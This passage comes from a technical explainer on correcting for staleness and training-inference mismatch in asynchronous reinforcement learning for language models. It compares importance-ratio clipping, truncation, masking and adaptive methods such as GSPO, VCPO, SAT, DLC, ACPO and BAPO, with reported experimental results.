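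By then the first 600 tokens are five updates old and the last 400 are three updates old, so the average staleness is 4.2. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits this number into the staleness that builds up during generation (here 1.2) and in the pool (here 3). Because one response can mix versions, μ must refer to the policy that generated each token.

Waiting time is often avoidable. If workers produce responses faster than the trainer uses them, a backlog forms, and every update makes each response in it one version older. The backlog doesn't help a trainer that is already busy, so discarding the surplus is useful. But discarding the oldest responses tends to remove long ones, which harder problems are more likely to need. Li, Ling and colleagues therefore count waiting time in full, but discount generation time when the new weights still give similar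 probabilities to the text already written. On six maths benchmarks, their method scored 18.7 per cent higher on average than unfiltered asynchronous training with the same time budget. It matched synchronous training with 47.1 per cent less GPU time.

Some systems run generation and training concurrently without using old data. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) presents one that, according to the paper's proof, stays strictly on-policy.

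### Staleness and mismatch are separate factors

Updating the weights is one reason why the trainer and the generator disagree about a token. They would also disagree if the weights were identical, because they are different programs. We can separate the two effects with a third probability, π_old, which the training software computes from the weights that generated the token. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, write the importance ratio as

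$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}}_{\text{staleness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\mu(a)}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer would have given it 0.40 with the same weights, and the trainer gives it 0.60 after several updates. The mismatch factor is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, the staleness factor is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and their product is 1.2. The product is closer to 1 than the staleness factor because the two errors partly cancel.

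The factors also behave differently over time. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models with a generator that stored its weights in 8-bit numbers. The mismatch stayed at a log-probability difference of about 0.02 per token for the whole run. With a 16-bit generator that kept its initial weights, the mismatch was below 0.001, but staleness grew about a hundredfold. Updating the generator's weights resets staleness to zero but doesn't change the mismatch.

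### PPO, GRPO and the policy that limits the step

PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch and limits how far they can move the policy. Its usual form treats π_old as the policy that generated the data. With r_t = π/π_old for token t and advantage A_t, it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the interval with the nearer endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2. The gradient is zero once r_t rises above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a token with a negative advantage. Otherwise, it is r_t A_t ∇log π, the ratio-weighted policy gradient.

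PPO normally trains a critic to estimate advantages. GRPO drops the critic and compares G responses to the same prompt:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

T_i is the number of tokens in response i, and R_i is its reward. The original version also has a KL penalty. If two of eight responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, every token in the two successes has an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the failures has −0.58. GRPO can't compute these advantages until every response in the group is finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this wait makes the finished responses even older.

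In both objectives, π_old generates the data and also anchors the step limit. This is a problem in an asynchronous system, where the trainer's policy can change before a batch arrives. Suppose μ gave a token a probability of 0.2, and the trainer gives it 0.3 when the batch arrives. If PPO divides by μ, the ratio starts at 1.5. With a positive advantage, the token is over the limit before the trainer takes a step on the batch.

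Decoupled PPO, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman introduced in 2021, gives the two roles to different policies. As Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, writes it, the objective is the average of

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

The *proximal policy* π_prox is a frozen copy of the trainer's policy, usually taken just before the batch. The first factor corrects for the data having come from a different policy, and the ratio inside the clip measures only movement since π_prox. In the example, the token gets a fixed weight of 1.5 and its clipped ratio starts at 1. AReaL uses this objective. Verl, the open-source training library that Li documents, supports it too, and also offers a two-policy mode that saves a pass through the network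 by using μ as the anchor.

### How much speed, at what lag?

AReaL sets a maximum staleness and holds back new prompts when generation gets too far ahead of training. *Relax* (2026) reports a speedup of up to 2.77 times. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to threefold for several asynchronous systems, including AReaL and the asynchronous training from human feedback that Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2024. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that transferring weights less often would make it easier to spread one run over several data centres.

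Those speedups are an incomplete measure because the model can learn less from a step on older data. Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B under different limits on how stale the data could be. Higher limits slowed learning during the first 400 steps, most clearly at a limit of 8.

In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw a collapse at the same lag. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and sent new weights to the generator either every step or every eight steps. The run with a lag of 1 stayed near 0.30 on their evaluation benchmark. The run with a lag of 8 peaked higher, at about 0.34, and would have looked better if the experiment had ended there, but it fell to 0.14 by step 449.

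The lag at which training fails varies. Huang and colleagues saw a collapse at a lag of 10 on maths problems, but at only 2 on a task with long responses and tool use. The learning rate may be part of the reason, since eight small updates can leave π closer to μ than two large ones. Li, Zhou and Lan cite a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which the collapse of asynchronous GRPO depended on staleness multiplied by the learning rate.

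### The same weights, different probabilities

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to a mismatch in training that was supposed to be on-policy. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 32 H100 GPUs, using vLLM to generate text and FSDP to compute gradients, both with the same weights. The two packages gave most tokens similar probabilities, but for certain tokens vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. Part of the gap arose because vLLM did not return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, so the group wrote a patch to make it do so.

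The rest comes from differences in rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and generation software chooses its order for speed. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the generator's most likely token was "that", but the trainer's was a colon followed by a line break.

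Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed *truncated importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu},\,C\Big).$$

V-trace puts the same kind of cap on its ratios. Li gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range for C. If the generator gave a token a probability near 1 and the trainer gives it a probability near 0, the weight is close to zero. The group's later workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025), reports that the correction improved ordinary 16-bit training and let the generator use faster 8-bit arithmetic without losing performance relative to 16-bit generation. Several open-source libraries adopted the method within weeks.

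### One ratio per token or one per response?

Truncated importance sampling usually weights each token by its own ratio, although a single final reward requires the product of the ratios for all tokens in the response. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, that product is about 21,000, but the token-level method gives each token a weight of 1.01.

But the token-level method is biased, because the text before and after each token still comes from μ. Li puts this bias on the order of T²Δ, where T is the response length and Δ is the largest gap between the two policies at any token. If Δ stays the same, doubling the length can quadruple the bias. He recommends token-level ratios when the policies are close and whole-response ratios when they are not, despite their higher variance.

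*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, uses one ratio per response but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})}\Big)^{1/T_i}.$$

It then applies PPO's clipping to s_i, so the whole response either contributes to the gradient or drops out. The argument is that the reward is assigned to the whole response, so the correction should apply to the whole response too. Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits.

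The table compares the three kinds of ratio on three invented responses of 1,000 tokens.

| Token ratios | Token-level weights | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.01 | 1.01 | about 21,000 | 1.01 |
| Half 1.1, half 0.9 | 1.1 or 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.995 |
| One 50, the rest 1 | 50 for one token, 1 for the rest | 50 | 1.004 |

The geometric mean stays near 1 in all three rows, which makes it stable but can hide large differences between the policies. In the second row, π is about 150 times less likely than π_old to produce the response, yet GSPO treats the two policies as nearly equal. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that taking the root reduces variance, but the resulting ratio is no longer the exact correction. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for applying the same correction to every part of a long chain of reasoning.

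*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proposes weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to that point, which it describes as unbiased and less noisy than the full product. This weight corrects for the text before the token, but the final reward still depends on how μ continued. The update can therefore be unbiased only if the advantage reflects how π would have continued.

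### Dropping tokens and whole responses

Masking removes a sample with an extreme ratio instead of capping its weight. IcePop, a masking rule that several recent models use, keeps a token only if its mismatch factor satisfies

$$\frac1c\le\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}\le c.$$

With c = 2, IcePop keeps a token if the trainer's and generator's probabilities for it are within a factor of two of each other. It then applies PPO's limit separately to the staleness factor. Guan and colleagues argue for separate rules because the rules have different purposes. A numerical error is equally suspect in either direction, so its limits should be symmetrical. PPO's limit is meant to stop a step from going too far, so it depends on the sign of the advantage. A single limit for both would have to be strict enough to catch numerical errors, which would slow learning down.

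Other rules mask whole responses. Li recommends this when the mismatch is severe and the responses with extreme ratios are more likely to be garbage than useful evidence. The obvious test, a fixed limit on the product of the token ratios, masks long responses more often than short ones. With a ratio of 1.1 per token, the product is 2.6 for a 10-token response and nearly 14,000 for a 100-token response. The model would therefore learn mostly from short responses.

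A limit on the geometric mean avoids this, though it has to be very tight. Li gives 0.999 to 1.001 as typical, which for 1,000 tokens still allows a product from 0.37 to 2.7. Huang and colleagues report that the training of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model from 2025, dropped responses that both exceeded a geometric-mean threshold and had a negative advantage.

### Removing the mismatch at its source

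The study that gave the "problem states" example also tested training with no mismatch. Its generation engine, VeXact, uses the trainer's model code and fixes the order of every sum, so the engine and the trainer produce identical log-probabilities. The first comparison trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with plain REINFORCE, which takes one step per batch and has no clipping to obscure the effect of the mismatch.

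The vLLM run improved until step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on a set of competition maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. A smaller model showed the same contrast. Nothing else differed between the runs, which is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin training.

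Training software can get the denominator of PPO's ratio in two ways, and both failed when Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO. The first is to recompute it in the trainer. The ratio then starts at 1 for every token, so it doesn't correct for the difference between the trainer's probability and the generator's. Reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. The usual KL measurements barely moved during the first decline. The second way is to use the probability that the generator reported. Reward then fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, reward held at around 0.93.

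Using the generator's probability puts the correct policy in the denominator, so the failure of this correction needs a different explanation. The proposed explanation is that the gradient improves the trainer's version of the model, but the improvement doesn't fully carry over to the generator's version. In a check on the first ten steps of training on grade-school maths, 17.3 per cent of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the check covered only ten steps on easy problems and the collapse took hundreds of steps.

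The study then tried to correct the vLLM runs. The best corrections truncated the token ratios and removed whole responses that had accumulated too much mismatch, and the resulting runs followed the VeXact run closely. Removing responses based on the mismatch factor worked better than removing them based on the total ratio, which supports keeping the factors separate.

Making the two programs agree exactly slows generation, so several groups have tried partial fixes. In 2025, Penghui Qi and colleagues proposed replacing BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, with FP16. FP16 covers a narrower range of magnitudes but rounds about eight times more finely, which keeps the two programs' results closer together.

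*Mixture-of-experts* models need another fix. They send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can send it through different ones in the trainer. Rollout Routing Replay (R3), also from 2025, records which experts the generator used and makes the trainer use the same ones. All of these methods address the mismatch factor, not staleness.

### Slowing down when a few responses dominate

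Huang and colleagues correct for staleness using the full product of ratios for each response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with data that was ten steps old, and capped the product at 8. This delayed collapse longer than any other form of clipping or masking they tested, but the run still failed. The earliest warning was a fall in the effective sample size, as a few responses came to dominate each batch. KL divergence then rose sharply and accuracy dropped.

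Their method, *variance-controlled policy optimisation* (VCPO), ties the learning rate to the effective sample size:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}.$$

Here ρ_off is the current batch's effective sample size divided by its actual size, and ρ_on is the same ratio measured at the start, when training is still on-policy. If this ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the learning rate drops to a third. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes.

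VCPO also replaces the group-mean baseline with the one that minimises variance under importance weights:

$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2},$$

where w_i is the ratio of response i and g_i is its log-probability gradient. Responses that would move the parameters most have the most influence on the baseline, which shrinks their advantages. If all the ratios and gradient sizes are equal, b* is the ordinary mean reward.

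On the tool-use task with a lag of 2, VCPO matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Training with truncated whole-response ratios but without these controls collapsed. Huang and colleagues report stable training at lags of up to 128 steps, in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A smaller step limits the damage from a bad batch, but the few responses with large weights still determine its direction.

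### Limits that tighten with the ratio

Yang and colleagues leave the learning rate alone and adjust PPO's limit for each token. Their method, the *staleness-adaptive trust region* (SAT), takes the size of each token's log-ratio, written u, and finds the 90th percentile q in the batch. Tokens below q keep the normal limit. For a token above it, SAT multiplies ε by

$$\frac{1}{1+(u/q)^2},$$

and does so only on the side where the ratio already lies. Suppose q is 0.05 and a token's log-ratio is 0.10, so that its ratio is about 1.105. The factor is 1/5, and the upper limit drops from 1.2 to 1.04. If the token has a positive advantage, it no longer contributes to the gradient, although the ordinary limit would have let it through.

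SAT combined with GSPO and routing replay scored 35.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition problems at a lag of 1 and 34.8 per cent at a lag of 8. Without routing replay, the score at a lag of 1 was 34.2 per cent. These are the best observed scores, so small differences between them mean little. The modest drop between lags is more informative, because a different method collapsed at a lag of 8. SAT sets its limits from the total log-ratio, so a numerical error and a real change in the policy tighten them equally. Guan and colleagues argue against this kind of shared limit.

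### When the old probability is missing

Treating the two factors separately requires π_old, which an asynchronous trainer may no longer be able to compute. The generator provides μ, and the trainer can always calculate π. But computing π_old requires running the old weights in the training software, and the trainer may have overwritten them several updates ago. If several versions of the weights generated a response, computing its π_old requires all of them.

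Guan and colleagues describe three ways to get the exact old probabilities. The system can store old weights and reload them, which takes memory and time. It can keep a second model that computes the old probabilities while training continues, which takes more hardware. Or it can interrupt generation before every update and compute the probabilities for all unfinished text while the weights are still loaded, which brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training is meant to remove.

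A common shortcut is to construct a policy between μ and π and use it in place of π_old. Guan and colleagues prove that the staleness and mismatch factors are then no longer independent, because both depend only on the total ratio, π/μ. For example, if the constructed policy is √(μπ), the halfway point on a logarithmic scale, both factors equal the square root of the total ratio. Limiting the staleness factor to 1.2 is then the same as limiting the total ratio to 1.44.

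Their own lightweight substitute is a running average of recent weights, adjusted for the delay in the system. They report that it improved both training speed and final performance, but acknowledge that it only approximates π_old.

### Which correction works for which source?

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared corrections across sources, using a method that needs no ratio. They split the expected update at each point in the text into two parts. The first is the covariance between advantages and log-probability gradients, which depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The second, which they call *drift*, is the average advantage times the average log-probability gradient, and it is zero on-policy.

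In the three-action example with no baseline, the uncorrected update was (+0.30, −0.25, −0.05). This is the sum of the drift, 0.5 × (0.6, −0.6, 0) = (+0.30, −0.30, 0), and the covariance, (0, +0.05, −0.05), so nearly all of the update was imitation of μ.

*Score centering* subtracts the generator's average log-probability gradient at every token, leaving only the covariance. In expectation, this is the same as using μ's mean reward given the preceding text as the baseline at each token. GRPO's group mean is a baseline for the prompt only. Halfway through a promising solution, the average advantage is positive even if it is zero for the prompt as a whole, so drift remains under GRPO.

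Marek and Ryabinin found that score centering alone worked best with a low-precision generator. When the generator received new weights only every 64 steps, combining centering with ratios worked better than centering alone. PPO trained successfully on stale data but collapsed with the low-precision generator.

Li, Zhou and Lan set out to explain this pattern. They use "training-inference mismatch" for the whole gap between π and μ, and "numerical discrepancy" for the part that remains when the weights are equal. They trained two small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training, averaged over three runs. The stale generator kept its initial weights throughout, except under the last correction in the table.

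| Correction | Low precision, 0.6B model | Stale, 0.6B model | Both, 0.6B model | Stale, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Truncated token ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 | 0.5 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 | 15.9 |
| Truncated ratio with centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 | – |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | – | 31.7 | 30.3 | 51.9 |
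| On-policy training | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 57.6 |
| Before training | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 33.4 |

Their explanation is that the low-precision generator biases every update by roughly the same small amount, and centering removes most of that bias. With a stale generator, they argue, any bias left after the correction moves π further from μ, which increases the bias in the next update. Their measurements fit this explanation. Under score centering, the remaining bias grew in proportion to how far the weights had moved, and by step 40 it was 2.5 times the noise in the gradient. With truncated ratios, it stayed within the noise.

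The ratios break the loop only while their values stay close to one another. At step 11 on the 1.7B model, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch and the model began to diverge from on-policy training. The *discrepancy-lag correction* (DLC) therefore clips the staleness factor, uses centering to remove the drift caused by numerical error, and sends new weights to the generator when the effective sample size falls below half the batch. Each 1.7B run needed to send new weights only once in 40 steps.

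Without the weight refresh, two of three runs ended below their starting accuracy, although their KL divergence from on-policy training looked normal. Li, Zhou and Lan measured that divergence on text from the stale generator, which almost never produced the tokens these models had shifted towards, so no reweighting of its samples could reveal the shift.

The two studies disagree most about PPO, which failed on stale data in the October runs. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the failure to the denominator of the importance ratio. Their PPO used the trainer's policy from just before each batch, so the ratio did not reflect how stale the data was. If the denominator is instead π_old computed from the generator's weights, the clip can respond to staleness. This explanation is plausible, but they tested that denominator only as part of DLC and did not isolate its effect.

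The evidence on truncated token ratios for numerical error is also less settled than the table suggests. They came close to on-policy accuracy in 40 steps, but they could still fail later. In the VeXact study, the GRPO run that recomputed its denominator took over 1,600 steps to collapse completely. The repairs that followed VeXact most closely also removed whole responses, and the study's main comparison of repairs had no run with token truncation alone.

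The studies of staleness disagree about what causes collapse. Huang and colleagues attribute it to variance, because a few heavily weighted responses dominate each batch, and they use a smaller step. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute it to a bias that reinforces itself, and they refresh the generator. Both use a fall in effective sample size as the warning sign, so such a fall is consistent with either explanation. Huang and colleagues used ratios for whole responses, while Li, Zhou and Lan used ratios for single tokens. The studies also used different optimisers and tasks.

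## Which samples gain or lose credit under clipping, truncation and masking?

Every correction described so far multiplies a sample's log-probability gradient by its advantage and by a second number, the *gradient multiplier*, which scales the sample's contribution to the update. The table gives this multiplier for successes (samples with a positive advantage) and failures (samples with a negative advantage), each at π/μ ratios of 4 and 0.1.

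| Sample | Ratio | No correction | Full ratio | Truncation at 2 | Masking outside 0.5 to 2 | PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Success | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Failure | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The full ratio makes each sample count as often as π would have produced it. Truncation halves the weight of the two samples that π favours and leaves the other two unchanged, so it undercounts whatever π has moved towards. Masking discards all four. This loses more at high ratios, where μ produces few examples of what π now does, than at low ratios, where the full ratio would have left each sample only a tenth of its weight.

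### The case that PPO leaves unbounded

PPO gives zero gradient to a success at a ratio of 4 and to a failure at 0.1, because either update would push the ratio further from 1. For a success at 0.1 or a failure at 4, the update would bring the ratio back towards 1, and PPO multiplies the gradient by the full ratio. That multiplier is below 1 for the success but has no fixed upper limit for the failure.

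Suppose μ gave a token a probability of 0.01, π now gives it 0.5, and the response failed. PPO multiplies the token's penalty by 50. That weight is correct on average because π would choose the token fifty times as often as μ did. But the response may have failed because of an arithmetic error two paragraphs later, and a single token with this much weight can dominate a batch.

In PPO's original setting, failures rarely have high ratios. Every ratio starts at 1, and updates against a failure lower its ratio, so only updates from other samples can raise it. With stale data, or with a generator that computes different probabilities from the trainer, a failure can have a high ratio before the first step.

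*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measures how much these rules change the gradient of GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping. Removing clipping made the gradient about 200 times as large, and replacing it with truncation made it 33 times as large. The on-policy gradient was almost exactly the same size as the clipped one, but the average angle between their 128 strongest directions in each layer was 47 degrees, where 0 means identical directions and 90 means unrelated ones. That angle is hard to interpret without knowing the angle between two on-policy gradients from different batches, but it suggests that a normal gradient size is poor evidence that clipping has preserved the on-policy update.

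### A success that the current policy would rarely produce

The largest disagreement about what training is for concerns the second row of the table. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time with a hint in its prompt, but would write the same solution only once in 10,000 attempts without the hint. If we train the model without the hint on responses generated with it, each success has a ratio of 0.0002. In a batch of 1,000 responses, the roughly 500 successes have a combined weight of 0.1, a tenth of the weight of one on-policy success.

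We can calculate how long learning takes by treating the whole solution as one action with a reward of 1 and everything else as another with a reward of 0. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the uncorrected update raises the solution's probability from 0.0001 to one half in about 10 average steps. The ratio-weighted update needs about 5,000. Truncation and PPO don't help, because neither changes a low ratio on a success.

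The slow update is correct, since the gradient of expected reward is close to zero where π almost never succeeds. It suits cases where the goal is to improve π at what it already does and the data comes from a recent copy of π. In those cases, if a success's ratio has fallen that far, later updates have made it less likely, and reinforcing it at full strength could undo those updates.

The uncorrected weight is more useful for teaching π something it would not find by itself, as with demonstrations, another model's solutions or hinted responses, but π also learns to imitate μ's other behaviors.

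The choice can also be accidental. If the trainer computes the ratio's denominator from its own weights and the prompt without the hint, every ratio starts at 1. The hinted successes then get full credit, even though the code contains an importance ratio.

If a sample's multiplier depends only on its ratio, as in exact importance sampling, a success and a failure at a ratio of 0.1 must get the same multiplier. Such a rule can't give rare successes full weight and also stop pushing down failures that have already become rare. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because it alters the balance between successes and failures equally at every ratio. TOPR's multipliers also depend on the sign of the advantage, so they can be equal for successes and failures at a ratio of 4 and differ tenfold at 0.1. This doesn't establish which kind of update is better.

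### Rare tokens reach the limits first

A fixed limit on the ratio affects tokens unequally. If μ gave a token a probability of 0.9, its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 never applies to it. A token with a probability of 0.01 under μ reaches the limit when π raises that probability to 0.012.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* uses this inequality to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Shenzhi Wang, Le Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training works better when it updates only high-entropy tokens, the ones chosen where the model is uncertain. Zhihe Yang, Xufang Luo and colleagues warned that year against letting low-probability tokens dominate the update. The two groups of tokens overlap heavily, but the first study made 16 updates on each batch of responses and the second made 2, so the first study's data became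 much more off-policy.

The explanation begins with how much the ratio varies. If an update changes each logit by a small random amount, a token with probability p has a ratio whose variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho\mid p)\approx\kappa^2(1-p)^2,$$

where ρ is the ratio and κ measures the size of the change. In a sample of 54,173 tokens, the researchers fitted an exponent of 1.90, close to the predicted 2. From their fitted curve, the ratio's standard deviation is about 0.07 for the rarest tokens and 0.008 for tokens with a probability of 0.9. A limit of 0.2 is therefore about three standard deviations away for the first group and 25 for the second.

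When the data is nearly on-policy, clipping removes few tokens, and low-probability tokens dominate the update because their log-probability gradients are larger. As the data becomes more off-policy, more low-probability tokens cross the clipping limits and drop out of the update. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on maths with GRPO, low-probability tokens had much larger gradients than high-probability tokens when the data was nearly on-policy, but smaller ones as it became more off-policy.

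A separate measurement shows that the update can be concentrated in low-probability tokens. The gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was about four times as large as the full gradient, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half the size of the full gradient. The gradient from some tokens can be larger than the full gradient if other tokens partly cancel it, or if each gradient is an average over its own tokens.

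The mathematical model of the reversal is less convincing than the measurement. It assumes that a token's advantage rises in proportion to its log-ratio, with no noise, so apart from a small offset, successes have always become more likely and failures less likely. The model therefore leaves out failures with a high ratio, the one case that PPO doesn't bound.

There is also a problem with the prediction itself. The researchers give a simpler version of the model in which ratios follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = κ(1 − p). If the link between advantage and ratio is equally strong for all tokens and the limits are symmetric, the expected push on a token's logit is proportional to

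$$\frac1\kappa\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}t^2\,e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,dt.$$

This quantity grows with σ, and σ grows as p falls, so rare tokens receive the larger push at every value of κ. The researchers report that the order reverses in their main version, which uses a log-normal distribution, under the same assumption of equal strength. But evaluating its formula for tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 gives the rarer token a push 27 times as large near on-policy, 10 times at κ = 1 and 6 times at κ = 5. A reversal would require a stronger link for common tokens or an effect that the model omits. The researchers describe the model's agreement with the measurements as qualitative.

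### Do adaptive limits help?

The proposed remedy, *adaptive clip policy optimisation* (ACPO), sorts tokens into five groups by their probability under μ and gives each group a clipping limit of 0.2 plus three times the standard deviation of its ratios. With the fitted variances, the limit would be about 0.39 for the least probable tokens and 0.22 for the most probable.

The table compares ACPO with other treatments after 2 and 16 updates per batch. The maths score is Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks, and the Countdown score is the best validation result for a 3-billion-parameter model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

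| Treatment | Maths, 2 updates | Maths, 16 updates | Countdown, 2 updates | Countdown, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the influence of rare tokens | 33.4 | 26.5 | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| Update only high-entropy tokens | 35.4 | 35.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| Update only low-entropy tokens | 35.6 | 30.1 | 61.8 | 74.0 |
| Truncation | 37.9 | 35.5 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| DAPO clipping | 38.7 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
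| ACPO | 39.9 | 38.7 | 75.7 | 76.3 |

Reducing the influence of rare tokens did worst on maths with 16 updates, which fits the explanation. If clipping has already removed many rare tokens, weakening the rest discards evidence that is still useful for training. The low-entropy results fit less well, since that treatment lost 5 points on maths but gained 12 on Countdown. Truncation lost 19 points on Countdown, while clipping's score stayed about the same.

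In the maths runs, the more off-policy setting also used minibatches a quarter of the size, so it made four times as many updates per pass through the data. These changes may explain part of the difference between the columns. ACPO led both maths averages, but DAPO scored higher on the 2024 AIME problems in both settings.

### Moving the upper and lower limits separately

Raising the upper limit restores credit to successes that have become more likely, and relaxing the lower limit restores the penalty on failures that have already become less likely. ACPO widens both limits together. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) moved them separately while training a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Raising the upper limit improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy, while relaxing the lower limit reduced performance and made entropy collapse sooner.

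They explain the difference by which tokens each limit admits. Tokens with extreme ratios in either direction tend to have low probabilities. Raising an unlikely token spreads probability more evenly, and lowering one concentrates it further on the likely tokens. In their approximation, entropy changes by

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\;A(a)\,\chi(a)\big),$$

where η is the step size, A is the advantage, and χ is 1 for tokens that survive clipping and 0 for the rest. Entropy falls when the surviving updates favour tokens that are already likely. Symmetric limits block many successes on unlikely tokens, which are among the updates that would have raised it.

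Xi and colleagues also found that successful responses contributed a minority of the tokens and of the policy-gradient loss. The model fails often early in training, and failures contain more tokens because it writes longer responses to hard problems. Their method, BAPO, raises the two clipping limits in small steps until successful responses contribute at least 40 per cent of the loss. The upper limit can rise from 1.2 to 3 and the lower from 0.6 to 0.9.

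BAPO averaged 83.5 per cent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.7 for GRPO and 81.3 before reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.7, 64.2 and 62.9. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these gains over GRPO amount to less than one problem per set. Averaging over 16 attempts reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The experiments with separate limits are more informative than the final scores because the two changes had opposite effects.

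This result is compatible with the finding of Le Roux and colleagues that training works best when failures have most of the weight. A lower bottom limit admits only failures that π has already moved away from, and TOPR reduces the weight of those same failures. The gradient measurements in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* also favour failures: the angle to the full update was 28 degrees for the gradient from failures and 41 degrees for the gradient from successes. Failures that π still produces are useful evidence under all three accounts. BAPO and ACPO don't change what happens to a failure with a high ratio, since both keep PPO's formula and alter only its limits.

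### Balancing the loss without knowing the behaviour policy

BAPO needs μ's probability for each token, whereas *ASymPO* tries to restore the balance between successes and failures using only π's probabilities. It divides each response's loss by the response's average negative log-probability per token, which it treats as a constant when computing the gradient. Each response's contribution to the loss then equals its advantage, so successes and failures balance within each group.

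In the argument for the method, clipping is an indirect way to get the same balance. If μ gave successes and failures similar average log-probabilities, and every ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, their contributions to the loss can't become very different. But clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay in that range, because it stops a sample's own gradient while updates from other samples can still move its ratio.

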